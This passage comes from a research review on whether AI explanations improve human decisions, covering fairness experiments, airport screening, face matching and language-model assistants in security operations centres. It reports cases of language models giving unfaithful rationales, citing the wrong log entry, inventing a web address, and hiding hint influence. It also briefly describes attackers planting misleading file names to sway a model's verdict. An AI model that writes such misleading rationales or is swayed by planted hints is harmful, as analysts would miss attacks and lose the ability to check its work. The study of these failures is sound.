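Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to decide from short biographies whether somebody was a professor or a teacher. The AI was prone to mistakes that followed stereotypes, labelling female professors as teachers and male teachers as professors. One group saw LIME explanations that highlighted gendered words, a second saw explanations that highlighted words related to the job, and a third saw no explanations. The two kinds of explanation came from models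 with different vocabularies, but the researchers made sure that both models gave identical recommendations.

People who saw gendered words highlighted thought the AI was less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted (Gallaga, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, University of Texas). Their overrides tended to go against the stereotype, for example by changing a woman's label from teacher to professor. This narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women.

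But they changed correct labels as readily as wrong ones, so their accuracy did not improve. They corrected some female professors' labels but made some female teachers' labels wrong. This may still be worthwhile for an organisation that mainly wants to spread errors more evenly, but it doesn't show that explanations helped anyone find the errors.

The gap widened with job-related words. The recommendations were no more or less fair than before, but the reasons looked respectable and people went along with the stereotypes more often. This is worrying for security tools, because an analyst might be suspicious of a model that shows "Country: Singapore +30" but see "login at 2 a.m. +30" as good security practice, even if the model uses London head office time and it is already morning in Singapore.

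#### Noticing unfairness and deciding less fairly

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested proxies for gender by asking 350 members of the public to predict whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a gender and trained models to favour men. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others saw a university, which could be a women's college, and worked with a model that used the university as a proxy for gender.

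Each participant judged ten applicants, then learned that the model was biased and judged ten more. Some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges women mostly attended. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the acceptance rate for women by the rate for men. The model accepted 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.67. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

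| Comparison | Model used gender | Model used university as a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations against none, before disclosure | People rated the model less fair, but their decisions favoured men more | No clear change in ratings, and decisions favoured men more |
| After disclosure against before, without explanations | No clear change | People rated the model less fair if they learned about the colleges, but no clear change in decisions |
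| After disclosure against before, with explanations | People accepted more women, but no clear change in the ratio | People rated the model less fair, and their decisions became more equal |
| Disclosure and explanations against neither | People rated the model less fair, but no clear change in the ratio | People rated the model less fair, but no clear change in the ratio |

Explanations alone therefore made decisions less fair even when people recognised the bias. Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Some who saw explanations described women's colleges as poor, apparently because the model had marked them down. One participant, who knew the model was biased, wrote that if the AI was discriminating "it probably has a good reason to".

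Disclosure helped people who had explanations of a model that used a proxy, but mostly by undoing the harm the explanations had caused. After the disclosure, their decisions were no fairer than those that people without explanations had made before it. All participants received the disclosure, so practice could account for part of the change between the two rounds. Practice is a less likely cause, though, because people without explanations had the same practice and their decisions did not become fairer.

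Participants were also more accurate when they saw explanations, but they did not necessarily judge the loans better. Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders so that women in the data were more often late with repayments, then used that link when estimating the correct answers. Anyone who followed the model's bias would therefore tend to score better.

Showing gender led to fairer outcomes in the biography experiment and less fair outcomes in the loan experiment. This may be because the biography explanations highlighted gendered words as the main basis for the prediction, which made the recommendation look dubious. The loan chart listed gender beside reasonable factors such as the size of the loan, so people could reject a woman's application and cite one of those factors instead. Security explanations usually look more like the loan chart.

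### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam piloted a biased model on real welfare applications from April to July 2023, in a process that resembled alert triage. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes how the model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of data to label each application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, and a third made the decision. The city trained staff and wrote instructions to discourage automation bias.

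The city found bias in testing and revised the model before the pilot. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. However, Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and that the city abandoned the system. That page summarises an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which obtained several versions of the model and data from the pilot.

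The pilot isn't enough to determine whether explanations helped, harmed or made no difference, because the public description doesn't establish that caseworkers saw any and there was no comparison group of caseworkers without them. According to the register, the algorithm makes clear which data led to a label. But the register doesn't specify whether those reasons appeared on a caseworker's screen, in a technical document or only in the developers' own tools.

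The pilot is better evidence about the limits of human review. The data listed in the register include housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, but not gender. If the model used only these data, its bias against women came through proxies, and a list of reasons would not have mentioned gender. Caseworkers who checked flagged applications also could not easily see the overall pattern, because unflagged applications went to another department.

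### One case cannot show unequal error rates

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one decision can't show a difference in error rates, because an error rate describes many decisions. Suppose the company with offices in London and Singapore counts a month of harmless logins.

| | London | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless logins | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless logins that the tool flagged | 100 | 50 |
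| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% |

All 150 false alarms come with the same explanation, "Login at night +30; unfamiliar address +25", which is accurate and sounds reasonable each time. Singapore's false-alarm rate is five times London's, but the analysts see twice as many false alarms from London, so they might even conclude that the tool is biased against London. To compare the rates, somebody has to count the 10,850 harmless logins that the tool didn't flag, which the analysts never see.

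Naming the office in the explanation would not solve the problem. "Singapore office +10" shows how the model calculated its score, but not how often the model is wrong about Singapore. The extra points could be justified if attackers target that office more often.

#### Correcting a bias after an audit finds it

A group-level audit provides the missing comparison. The company takes a random sample of decisions, including logins that the tool let through, finds out what happened in each case and calculates the error rates for each office. It can then look for the cause, which here is that the model uses London time and so treats every Singapore morning as the middle of the night.

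Analysts can't tell from the audit which Singapore alerts are false. Suppose the tool flags six real attacks on Singapore accounts as well as the 50 harmless logins. If analysts hear that the tool is unfair to Singapore and dismiss half of the Singapore alerts at random, they will on average clear 25 harmless logins and miss three attacks. Singapore's false-alarm rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, so the decisions look fairer. But if a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the dismissals prevent 25 units of harm and cause 30.

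Analysts would do better to check the local time of each login, and it would be better still if the model's maintainers corrected the clock. An explanation helps here by showing analysts which alerts depended on the hour. This may be why disclosure and explanations together worked better than disclosure alone in the loan experiment's proxy condition, where people needed to know both that the model was biased and which feature carried the bias.

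Audits have their own limits. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, notes that methods for detecting bias often target a single type and require knowing about it in advance. An audit that compares men with women won't find a problem with how the tool treats the Singapore office. Small groups are also hard to assess. If the tool misses five of ten attacks on Singapore accounts, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 19 to 81 per cent.

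The organisation also has to decide what counts as equal treatment, such as flagging the same share of logins in each office, having the same false-alarm rate or catching the same share of attacks. A model usually can't achieve all three when attacks are more common in one office. Amsterdam's experience suggests repeating the audit after launch, because the favourable results of its analysis before the pilot were not repeated with live applications.

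Explanation quality can also differ between groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill from video and highlights the moments that support its rating. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its explanations for one skill scored about 0.54 for operations on smaller prostates and about 0.47 for operations on larger ones. A security tool might likewise explain alerts from London better than alerts from Singapore, and the company would find out only by comparing the two sets of explanations.

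## Do explanations help in baggage screening, face matching and phishing checks?

Of these security tasks, baggage screening shows the clearest benefit from explanations. Untrained people find prohibited items better and faster when the AI marks the suspicious object than when it only says the bag contains one. The main face-matching experiments gave people an algorithm's verdict without reasons. Recent phishing studies offer more evidence about whether people like explanations than about whether explanations improve their decisions.

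### A red box as a minimal explanation

When an airport scanner detects a possible threat, it can draw a red box around it on the X-ray image. The box shows what triggered the alarm but not why it might be dangerous. Researchers call the box a direct cue. An indirect cue, such as the word "Target" above the image, gives only the verdict, so comparing the two cues separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict.

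Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, compared direct and indirect cues with 140 people searching X-ray images. Twenty worked without help. The others used a system of either low or high reliability and had direct cues, indirect cues or a free choice between direct, indirect and no cues. Direct cues had a clear advantage in both detection and speed, but letting people choose their cues brought no benefit.

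This is probably because people given an indirect cue still have to search the whole bag, while a box shows them which object to check. The finding therefore supports pointing people to the evidence, but it provides little basis for judging reasons given in words or feature scores.

Trained screeners may gain less from automated cues than novices do. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students. Half of each group used a system that was 75 per cent reliable and could switch between no cue, an indirect cue and a box, while the rest worked unaided. Students with the system detected guns and knives better than students without it, but screeners showed no such improvement.

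Screeners followed the system's advice more often than students did, although both groups rated their trust in it about equally. The researchers suggest that screeners may have used the advice to confirm decisions they had already made. Part of the difference could also be due to skill, because a screener who would have spotted the knife anyway will agree with a correct alarm more often. With only 15 people in each arm, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit for screeners. It also can't show whether boxes helped more than plain alarms, because participants chose their own cues.

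### Professional screeners and explosives alarms

Explosives are harder to judge from a box drawn on the X-ray image. Trained screeners can recognise a complete bomb by its wires, detonator and power source, but a block of explosive on its own often looks like a harmless organic mass, so a screener who looks inside the box may still not know what it is.

*Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss security-screening research centre CASRA, describes an experiment on this problem by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger. Professional screeners worked with one of three simulated explosives detectors, all of which drew boxes.

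| Detector | Explosives flagged | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to airport machines of the time | 86% | 20% | About 30% | 28% |
| Set to raise fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | About 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | About 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted too few of the important alarms, dismissing about half of the first detector's correct alarms on bare explosives. Their trust still looked very well calibrated overall, because they accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were right.

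The screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also dismissed most of the first detector's false alarms, so they stopped harmless bags at a similar rate with all three detectors.

The problem could be worse at a real checkpoint, where threats are rarer. The published rates imply that about one test image in 11 contained explosives. CASRA puts the figure for real checkpoints at 1 to 2 per cent, including the fake threats that airports use to test staff. At that base rate, only about 4 to 8 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be right. Screeners who matched their behaviour to those odds would dismiss almost every alarm.

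Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, compared letting screeners judge the boxes with automatically sending every flagged bag for a second search. The automatic rule led to better detection than either boxes or no automation, but slightly more false alarms. CASRA similarly recommends that if fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct, screeners should have clear instructions to send every flagged bag for a second search. In that search, staff can open the bag or test it for traces of explosive, which is far more conclusive than looking at the image again. CASRA considers this feasible without extra staff if the detector flags about 5 per cent of bags, but not if it flags 20 per cent.

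### Boxes around the wrong object

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, tested how easily people can reject a false alarm. All 120 participants, who were psychology students, saw boxes marking objects. For half, the false alarms marked objects that resembled a weapon, such as a metal support shaped a little like a gun. For the other half, they marked objects that clearly weren't weapons, such as a plastic box.

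| | False boxes on weapon-like objects | False boxes on obviously harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without (d′) | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Alarms that students accepted | 79% | 70% |

These d′ values correspond to about 86 and 90 per cent correct decisions for someone who leans towards neither answer. (The paper's abstract reverses the direction of both effects, but its results and discussion match the table.) The students' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

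The researchers point out that a more capable detector could therefore make its operators less accurate. If its remaining mistakes all involve objects that look like weapons, operators will no longer be able to spot them by glancing inside the box. However, this comparison kept the number of mistakes constant, and a better detector would normally make fewer.

#### A correct rejection and a missed knife

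A box can also mark a harmless object when there is a real threat elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied these misplaced boxes in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysing results from 99 professional screeners. The simulated detector covered only explosives, but screeners also had to find guns and knives. The detector flagged 75 per cent of bombs and about 7 per cent of other images.

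For one group, the detector's wrong boxes all appeared on harmless bags. For another, they all appeared on bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag. A third group saw a mixture. Each group found between 90 and 93 per cent of the bombs, so screeners caught most of those that the detector missed. But they missed more knives when some of the boxes were misplaced, a difference of about 8 per cent between conditions.

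Screeners knew in advance that boxes could be misplaced, had practised with feedback and recognised most of the misplaced boxes as wrong. One possible explanation is that they checked the box, correctly decided it did not contain a bomb, and stopped searching too soon. Huegli and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan that found a larger effect, with students missing most of the knives when the box was in the wrong place.

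The size of the effect on professionals is uncertain. The mixed group had half as many misplaced boxes as the second group, yet did no better at finding knives. It also found fewer guns than the first group. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who happened to be in each group. All the screeners had boxes, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more knives without them.

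Showing the box later might help. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) discusses research on medical images in which computer marks seemed to do more harm when readers saw them immediately than when they saw them after making an initial decision. Airports could let screeners search first, but screeners often have only about 15 seconds per bag.

### Adding a rationale or a confidence level

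Half of the 120 students in the experiment on weapon-like objects also read a short note explaining that the detector made mistakes because it could confuse a harmless object with a similar-looking weapon. Both halves saw the same kinds of boxes, so the experiment separates the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. The note did not significantly affect detection or trust. Students who read it took longer to report a weapon (1.59 seconds versus 1.37) and, with the less reliable system, longer to clear a bag (4.50 seconds versus 3.54).

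The rationale was brief general advice that students read once, so a reason specific to each bag might work better. It also described mistakes that only half of the students would see, because the other half were shown false boxes on objects that looked nothing like weapons. But the rationale did not clearly help either half.

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) compared alarms with and without confidence levels in a simulated subway checkpoint. Each of 18 students used both a plain alarm that read "Danger" or "Safe" and a graded alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Both alarms marked detected objects with a box, so they differed only in the confidence information.

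When the system was right 90 per cent of the time, students did significantly worse with the graded alarm than with the plain one. Their d′ was 1.87 with the graded alarm and about 2.8 with the plain alarm, while the system's own d′ was 2.56. At 70 and 80 per cent reliability, their performance with the two alarms did not differ significantly.

The graded messages contained useful information. At 90 per cent reliability, "Danger" was right in 24 of every 27 cases and "Warning" in only 3 of every 7, so a perfect decision-maker would have done at least as well with the grades as without them. Perhaps the uncertain messages led students to overrule good advice. But each reliability level had only six students, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system, which is a questionable reason in a study of whether people do worse than the system. The result therefore needs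 a larger replication.

### Face matching: the effect of a verdict alone

An algorithm's verdict influences people's face matching even when, as in a passport check, they can see both faces and verify the verdict themselves. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some first saw a decision on whether the faces belonged to the same person, supposedly made by a computer or another human, and others saw none. The decision shifted people's judgements, and it made no difference whether they thought it came from a human or a computer.

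In an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, a fictitious algorithm gave the right answer for 60 per cent of face pairs, a wrong answer for 20 per cent and no answer for the rest. People were more accurate when the algorithm's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when they were told to ignore it, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). That paper also reports that people relied on automation more when they had less time.

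Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that algorithms' decisions swayed people more when masks made faces harder to compare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) concludes from the few earlier studies that teams of people and algorithms perform far from ideally, although, according to its title, the technology helps people with rare mismatches. These mismatches are the cases that matter most at a border, where nearly every traveller is genuine.

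This evidence shows how much a verdict alone can affect decisions, but it doesn't show whether explanations help, because a label such as "same person" gives no reason. If officers became more likely to accept matches after their software began highlighting parts of the face, the verdict could have caused much of the change. A fair test would show trained examiners or border officers the same verdicts with and without the highlighted regions, or with and without a similarity score.

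Highlighting might not protect officers from a wrong match. They could see within a second that the eyes in two photos look alike, but strangers can have similar eyes, and one person can look quite different after ten years. A similarity score would be even harder to check, because nothing in either photo shows whether, say, 82 is too high.

Howard's result also matters for the EU rule that two people must separately confirm some biometric matches. If a colleague's decision sways people as much as a computer's, the second officer should judge the faces before seeing the first officer's decision. If both have already seen the algorithm's result, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

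### Phishing explanations for ordinary users

Phishing studies mostly involve people judging their own email, not operators reviewing other people's. The cleanest comparison is still the spam experiment at Sandia, which found that explanations did not improve overall accuracy.

*PiMRef* (2025) describes a phishing detector and a small user study of its explanations. After a five-minute tutorial, twenty students and researchers with a computing background judged five phishing emails and five genuine ones. Only one of the two groups saw the detector's explanations. The phishing emails posed as invitations from conferences or journals, while the genuine ones were account-security notices, chosen because their urgent tone resembles phishing. Participants who saw the explanations rated their helpfulness at 4.7 out of 5.

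That rating is an opinion, and a study of this size could detect only a very large improvement in accuracy. Even if each person's answers were independent, 100 judgements from ten people in each group would be enough to reliably detect only a rise from about 70 per cent to at least 86 per cent. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, because an explanation of why an email is phishing also reveals the verdict.

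In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025), 30 users gave a detector's explanations average scores of 4.34 for clarifying the result and 4.22 for being concise and focused. The explanations emphasise cues such as urgency, account-related words and requests for suspicious actions. A reader can confirm these cues in seconds, but genuine security notices like those in the PiMRef study may also contain them. A clear explanation could therefore lead someone to delete a real warning from their bank.

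*MultiPhishGuard* (2025) presents a detector that writes a plain-language summary for ordinary users and offers more detail, such as analysis of email headers, in an "Expert Mode". Its developers left usability testing of these explanations for future work.

#### Reasons for "malicious" and reasons for "harmless"

The sample rationales from Bono's experiment with professional analysts suggest why one kind of mistake was harder to catch than the other. The rationale for a malicious email describes a fake DocuSign notification with a link to a domain that doesn't belong to the company. An analyst can check this by inspecting the link.

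The rationale for a harmless email includes the claim that "all analysis found no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". To verify this, an analyst would have to repeat the analysis. It also lists a consistent sender domain, branding and unsubscribe options, but a careful attacker can copy branding and add an unsubscribe link.

This difference may partly explain why false all-clears did the most harm in that experiment, although Bono had also told analysts that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were more reliable.

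### When a quick check is not enough

In baggage screening, face matching and phishing checks, how quickly people can check an explanation matters less than whether the check shows whether the AI is right. If explanations help by reducing the effort of checking the AI, we would instead expect the ones people can check fastest to work best.

| What the operator sees | Can they check it quickly? | Does the check settle the question? | Result |
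|---|---|---|---|
| Box around a gun or knife | Yes | Usually | Untrained people did better than with an alarm alone |
| Box around a bare explosive | Yes | Often not | Screeners dismissed about half of one detector's correct alarms |
| Box around a harmless object, with a knife elsewhere | Yes | Only for the marked object | Screeners missed more knives |
| "Same person" label beside two faces | Yes | Often not | The label shifted people's judgements |
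| Claim that an email shows no sign of phishing | No | No | Analysts missed more attacks |

When a check of the AI's answer is inconclusive, people can wrongly reject the answer or wrongly accept it. Screeners rejected correct alarms about explosives, while people comparing faces accepted wrong labels. The screeners had seen many false alarms, which may have made them doubt later alarms. People's experience of the AI's errors also affects whether they follow it too much or too little, so we can't predict this from the explanation alone.

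A screener can check a misplaced box, reach the right conclusion about it and still make the wrong decision about the bag. The same could happen with the clerk's 2:10 a.m. alert. A log line showing an approved backup job explains where the six gigabytes went, and an analyst can confirm it within a minute. But an analyst who closes the alert after checking the backup would miss an intruder who used the clerk's account for something else that night.

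## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model can explain an alert in clear, specific prose, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the verdict, and the evidence it cites may not support them. In the clearest experiment so far, written explanations made members of the public more likely to accept an AI's answers, including wrong ones, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. None of the SOC studies compared the same verdict with and without a written explanation, so most of the evidence about analysts comes from observing them at work and asking for their opinions.

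SHAP values are calculated from the model they explain, and anyone who has that model can repeat the calculation. A language model writes a rationale by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and nothing in that process forces the stated reasons to match whatever produced the verdict.

In some SOC tools, the language model also investigates alerts. It searches the logs, reads the results and writes a conclusion, while ordinary software records each query and what it returned. Analysts can check that record against the original logs even if the model's rationale doesn't reliably show how it reached its conclusion.

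### A rationale that cites the wrong log entry

Suppose an AI investigates the clerk's 2:10 a.m. login and recommends closing the alert as harmless. According to its rationale, the six-gigabyte transfer was the approved nightly backup, and entry 4471 in the storage log shows that the backup started at 2:30 a.m. The rationale sounds convincing, but entry 4471 describes a different transfer.

| | Transfer in the alert | Log entry 4471 |
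|---|---|---|
| Start time | 2:30 a.m. | 2:30 a.m. |
| Size | 6 GB | 6 GB |
| Source | The clerk's account | A finance server |
| Destination | An outside storage service | The company's archive |

An analyst would find the mistake within a minute by opening the entry, but never by rereading the rationale. Another warning sign is that the investigation record includes no search for who controls the outside storage account. This is harder to notice because the analyst has to think of a query the AI didn't run.

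The rationale could still be faithful if the model did confuse the two transfers. Or the model might have classified the alert as harmless because most night-time transfers in past tickets were harmless, and cited the log entry afterwards. The analyst can reject the rationale without knowing which happened, but the tool's maintainers need to know because the two faults have different remedies.

Banstola and colleagues found a similar mistake in the assistant they built for a university's SOC. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their public internet address. Some malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to one malware sample as background. The assistant reported the sample as if it were on the computer, even though it had written in its own draft that it found no matching activity there. The analyst closed the ticket as harmless.

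### Do written reasons match what produced the verdict?

An explanation can be plausible, meaning it sounds reasonable to people, without being faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws this distinction and applies it to statements such as "I'm uncertain", which can change when the task is framed differently even if the model's working state stays the same. Analysts should therefore be wary of treating such statements as confidence scores.

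Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they often change one detail of a case and check whether the model's answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model might interpret this as generous, but change its answer if Jordan stays late "secretly". A faithful explanation mentions the secrecy if and only if it changed the answer. In a SOC, researchers could add the word "contractor" to an employee's record. If this changed the verdict to "suspicious" but the rationale mentioned only the time of the login, the rationale would be unfaithful because it left out the detail that changed the verdict.

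This kind of test has limits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single changed verdict might be due to chance. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. All were open-weight, meaning that organisations can download and run them. The researchers added misleading hints to questions and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8 per cent, neither mentioned it. An analyst who read only the final answer would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

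The rate may differ for ordinary evidence, but attackers could plant their own hints. An intruder might name a stolen archive "approved-backup", and the rationale might cite the hour and the file size without mentioning the name that influenced the verdict.

Other results are more encouraging. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model in the main comparison, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models how to edit a case so that their own answer would change, then made the edit. The answer changed as predicted more often for larger models, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such steady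 improvement beyond a modest level of capability.

The reasons a language model writes give some information about the model, but they sometimes leave out important influences on its answer, and a reader can't tell from the text when this has happened.

### Reasons, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how written explanations affect reliance. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly.

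Participants had help from "Theta", a fictitious AI whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine based on language models. Theta gave its answers alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Every participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of the four formats.

The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates. The final column assumes that people would behave the same way with a more reliable AI.

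| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct decisions, AI right 50% of the time | Estimated correct decisions, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as they had for the beer reviews and law school questions. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as calibration requires. People followed wrong answers unusually often throughout because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions on which the wrong answer tended to seem more plausible.

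The best format depends on how reliable the AI is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. At 90 per cent reliability, adding an explanation to the sources would raise accuracy by about five points, but people would also accept nine more of every 100 wrong answers. On these figures, sources alone would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A SOC might well consider the harm that great when the AI wrongly labels an alert harmless and accepting the label means missing an attack.

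Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Some participants said that just seeing sources made an answer more credible, so a citation like entry 4471 could do harm if nobody opens it.

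Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still followed the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it did not. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but they occurred on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

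In a separate study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses explained somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, often because the responses listed steps or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

The effects may be smaller in a SOC, because security analysts know more about their subject than these participants knew about world trivia and can search for their own evidence. But analysts have less time per decision than they would like, and novices in Rajhans's experiment sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically.

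### What analysts kept and what they changed

In two recent studies, researchers worked inside active SOCs and built language-model assistants with the analysts. One study was at a university, where Banstola and colleagues compared the assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets.

Analysts kept at least part of the assistant's text on 91 per cent of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67 per cent and kept its recommendation on 69 per cent. They usually either filed the draft almost unchanged or wrote most of the report themselves. On 34 tickets, they deleted the assistant's recommended action.

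The published counts imply the following changes to its verdicts.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst's final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | Harmless on all 38 |
| Uncertain | 40 | Harmless on 26, uncertain on 12, malicious on 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | Malicious on 22, uncertain on 1, harmless on 7 |

Analysts lowered 34 verdicts and raised only two. Many of these changes were sensible. Fifteen of the alerts that went from "uncertain" to "harmless" concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. These tunnels look suspicious in isolation, but analysts knew that students often set them up, a fact that was not in any database available to the assistant.

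Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will overtrust AI. Analysts challenged the assistant, and one who asked where a suspicious web address had come from found that the assistant had made it up. But the changes analysts made to its verdicts mostly show them correcting an overcautious tool. They accepted all 38 "harmless" verdicts, and errors in verdicts of this kind did the most damage in Microsoft's phishing experiment. All 38 may have been right, since attacks are rare, but nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so an attack that both the assistant and the analyst missed would not appear in these data.

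*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in a multinational company's SOC with 18 participants, including analysts, managers and members of related teams. The researchers built one tool that wrote search queries for the SIEM, one that drafted reports on the causes of incidents, and one that looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security system.

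Analysts disliked the first version of the query tool. It had learned mainly from the security vendor's published examples, and it filled in search terms with generic or invented values because it couldn't take in the details of an alert. The researchers added a box for pasting logs and collected examples from the analysts' own investigations. Analysts then used the tool more often and said it disrupted their work less.

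Hahn and colleagues report that analysts treated outputs as provisional and judged them by whether they were quick to inspect, stayed consistent across similar inputs, and saved more effort than they took to verify. None of these criteria requires a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The tool for incident reports had instructions to cite its evidence and to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing.

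The researchers drew these interpretations from interviews and observations, and did not measure whether decisions improved. In both SOCs, they had built the tools they were assessing and were available to fix problems. Both SOCs also hosted relatively small models themselves to keep confidential data under the organisation's control. The university used its own hardware, and the company used part of a graphics processor from its cloud provider. If larger models do give more faithful explanations, the need for confidentiality could leave some SOCs with less faithful ones.

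### Why practitioners fear over-reliance and adopt AI anyway

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about language models with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. Seven were analysts, and the rest were engineers, managers or specialists who test defences by attacking them. The researchers asked participants to rate five risks, including over-reliance, bias and hallucination (a language model's tendency to make things up).

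Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview. They feared that an analyst would believe a wrong "harmless" verdict and miss an attack. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, inexperience and habit, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. They also said that sharing a decision with an AI can make analysts feel less personally responsible for it.

They disagreed about whether explanations would help. Many wanted reasons and sources so they could verify an assessment. Others pointed out that a model can give reasoning that looks sound for a wrong answer and that its citations aren't always reliable, which fits both Kim's results and the invented log entry.

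Participants showed little concern about bias, and many dismissed it altogether, though some had seen models flag emails as phishing because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. Such a model could raise more false alarms about people who write in a second language. Analysts can't see unequal error rates like this from individual explanations, so participants' lack of concern isn't evidence that bias is rare.

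Despite these worries, many were keen to adopt language models because they felt pressure to keep up with competitors and attackers. Almost all mentioned a precaution called retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents to draw on, but only one reported using it. It might prevent the kind of mistake one manager described, in which a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible theft because it had no information about the company's normal routines.

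The study recruited people who already used language models, and its question about over-reliance may have made that risk seem more important. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some opinions are about models that are now outdated.

Vendors' surveys, including those about trust, are weaker evidence. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for investigating alerts. In that survey, 39 per cent of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations, and 55 per cent of alerts were never investigated. Both figures come from the company itself and support its case for buying such a product.

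### Microsoft's trials test the whole assistant

Microsoft has run several trials of Security Copilot, its language-model assistant for security and IT staff. The results are favourable, but they can't show what the explanations contributed, because people with Copilot also had its searches, summaries and recommendations.

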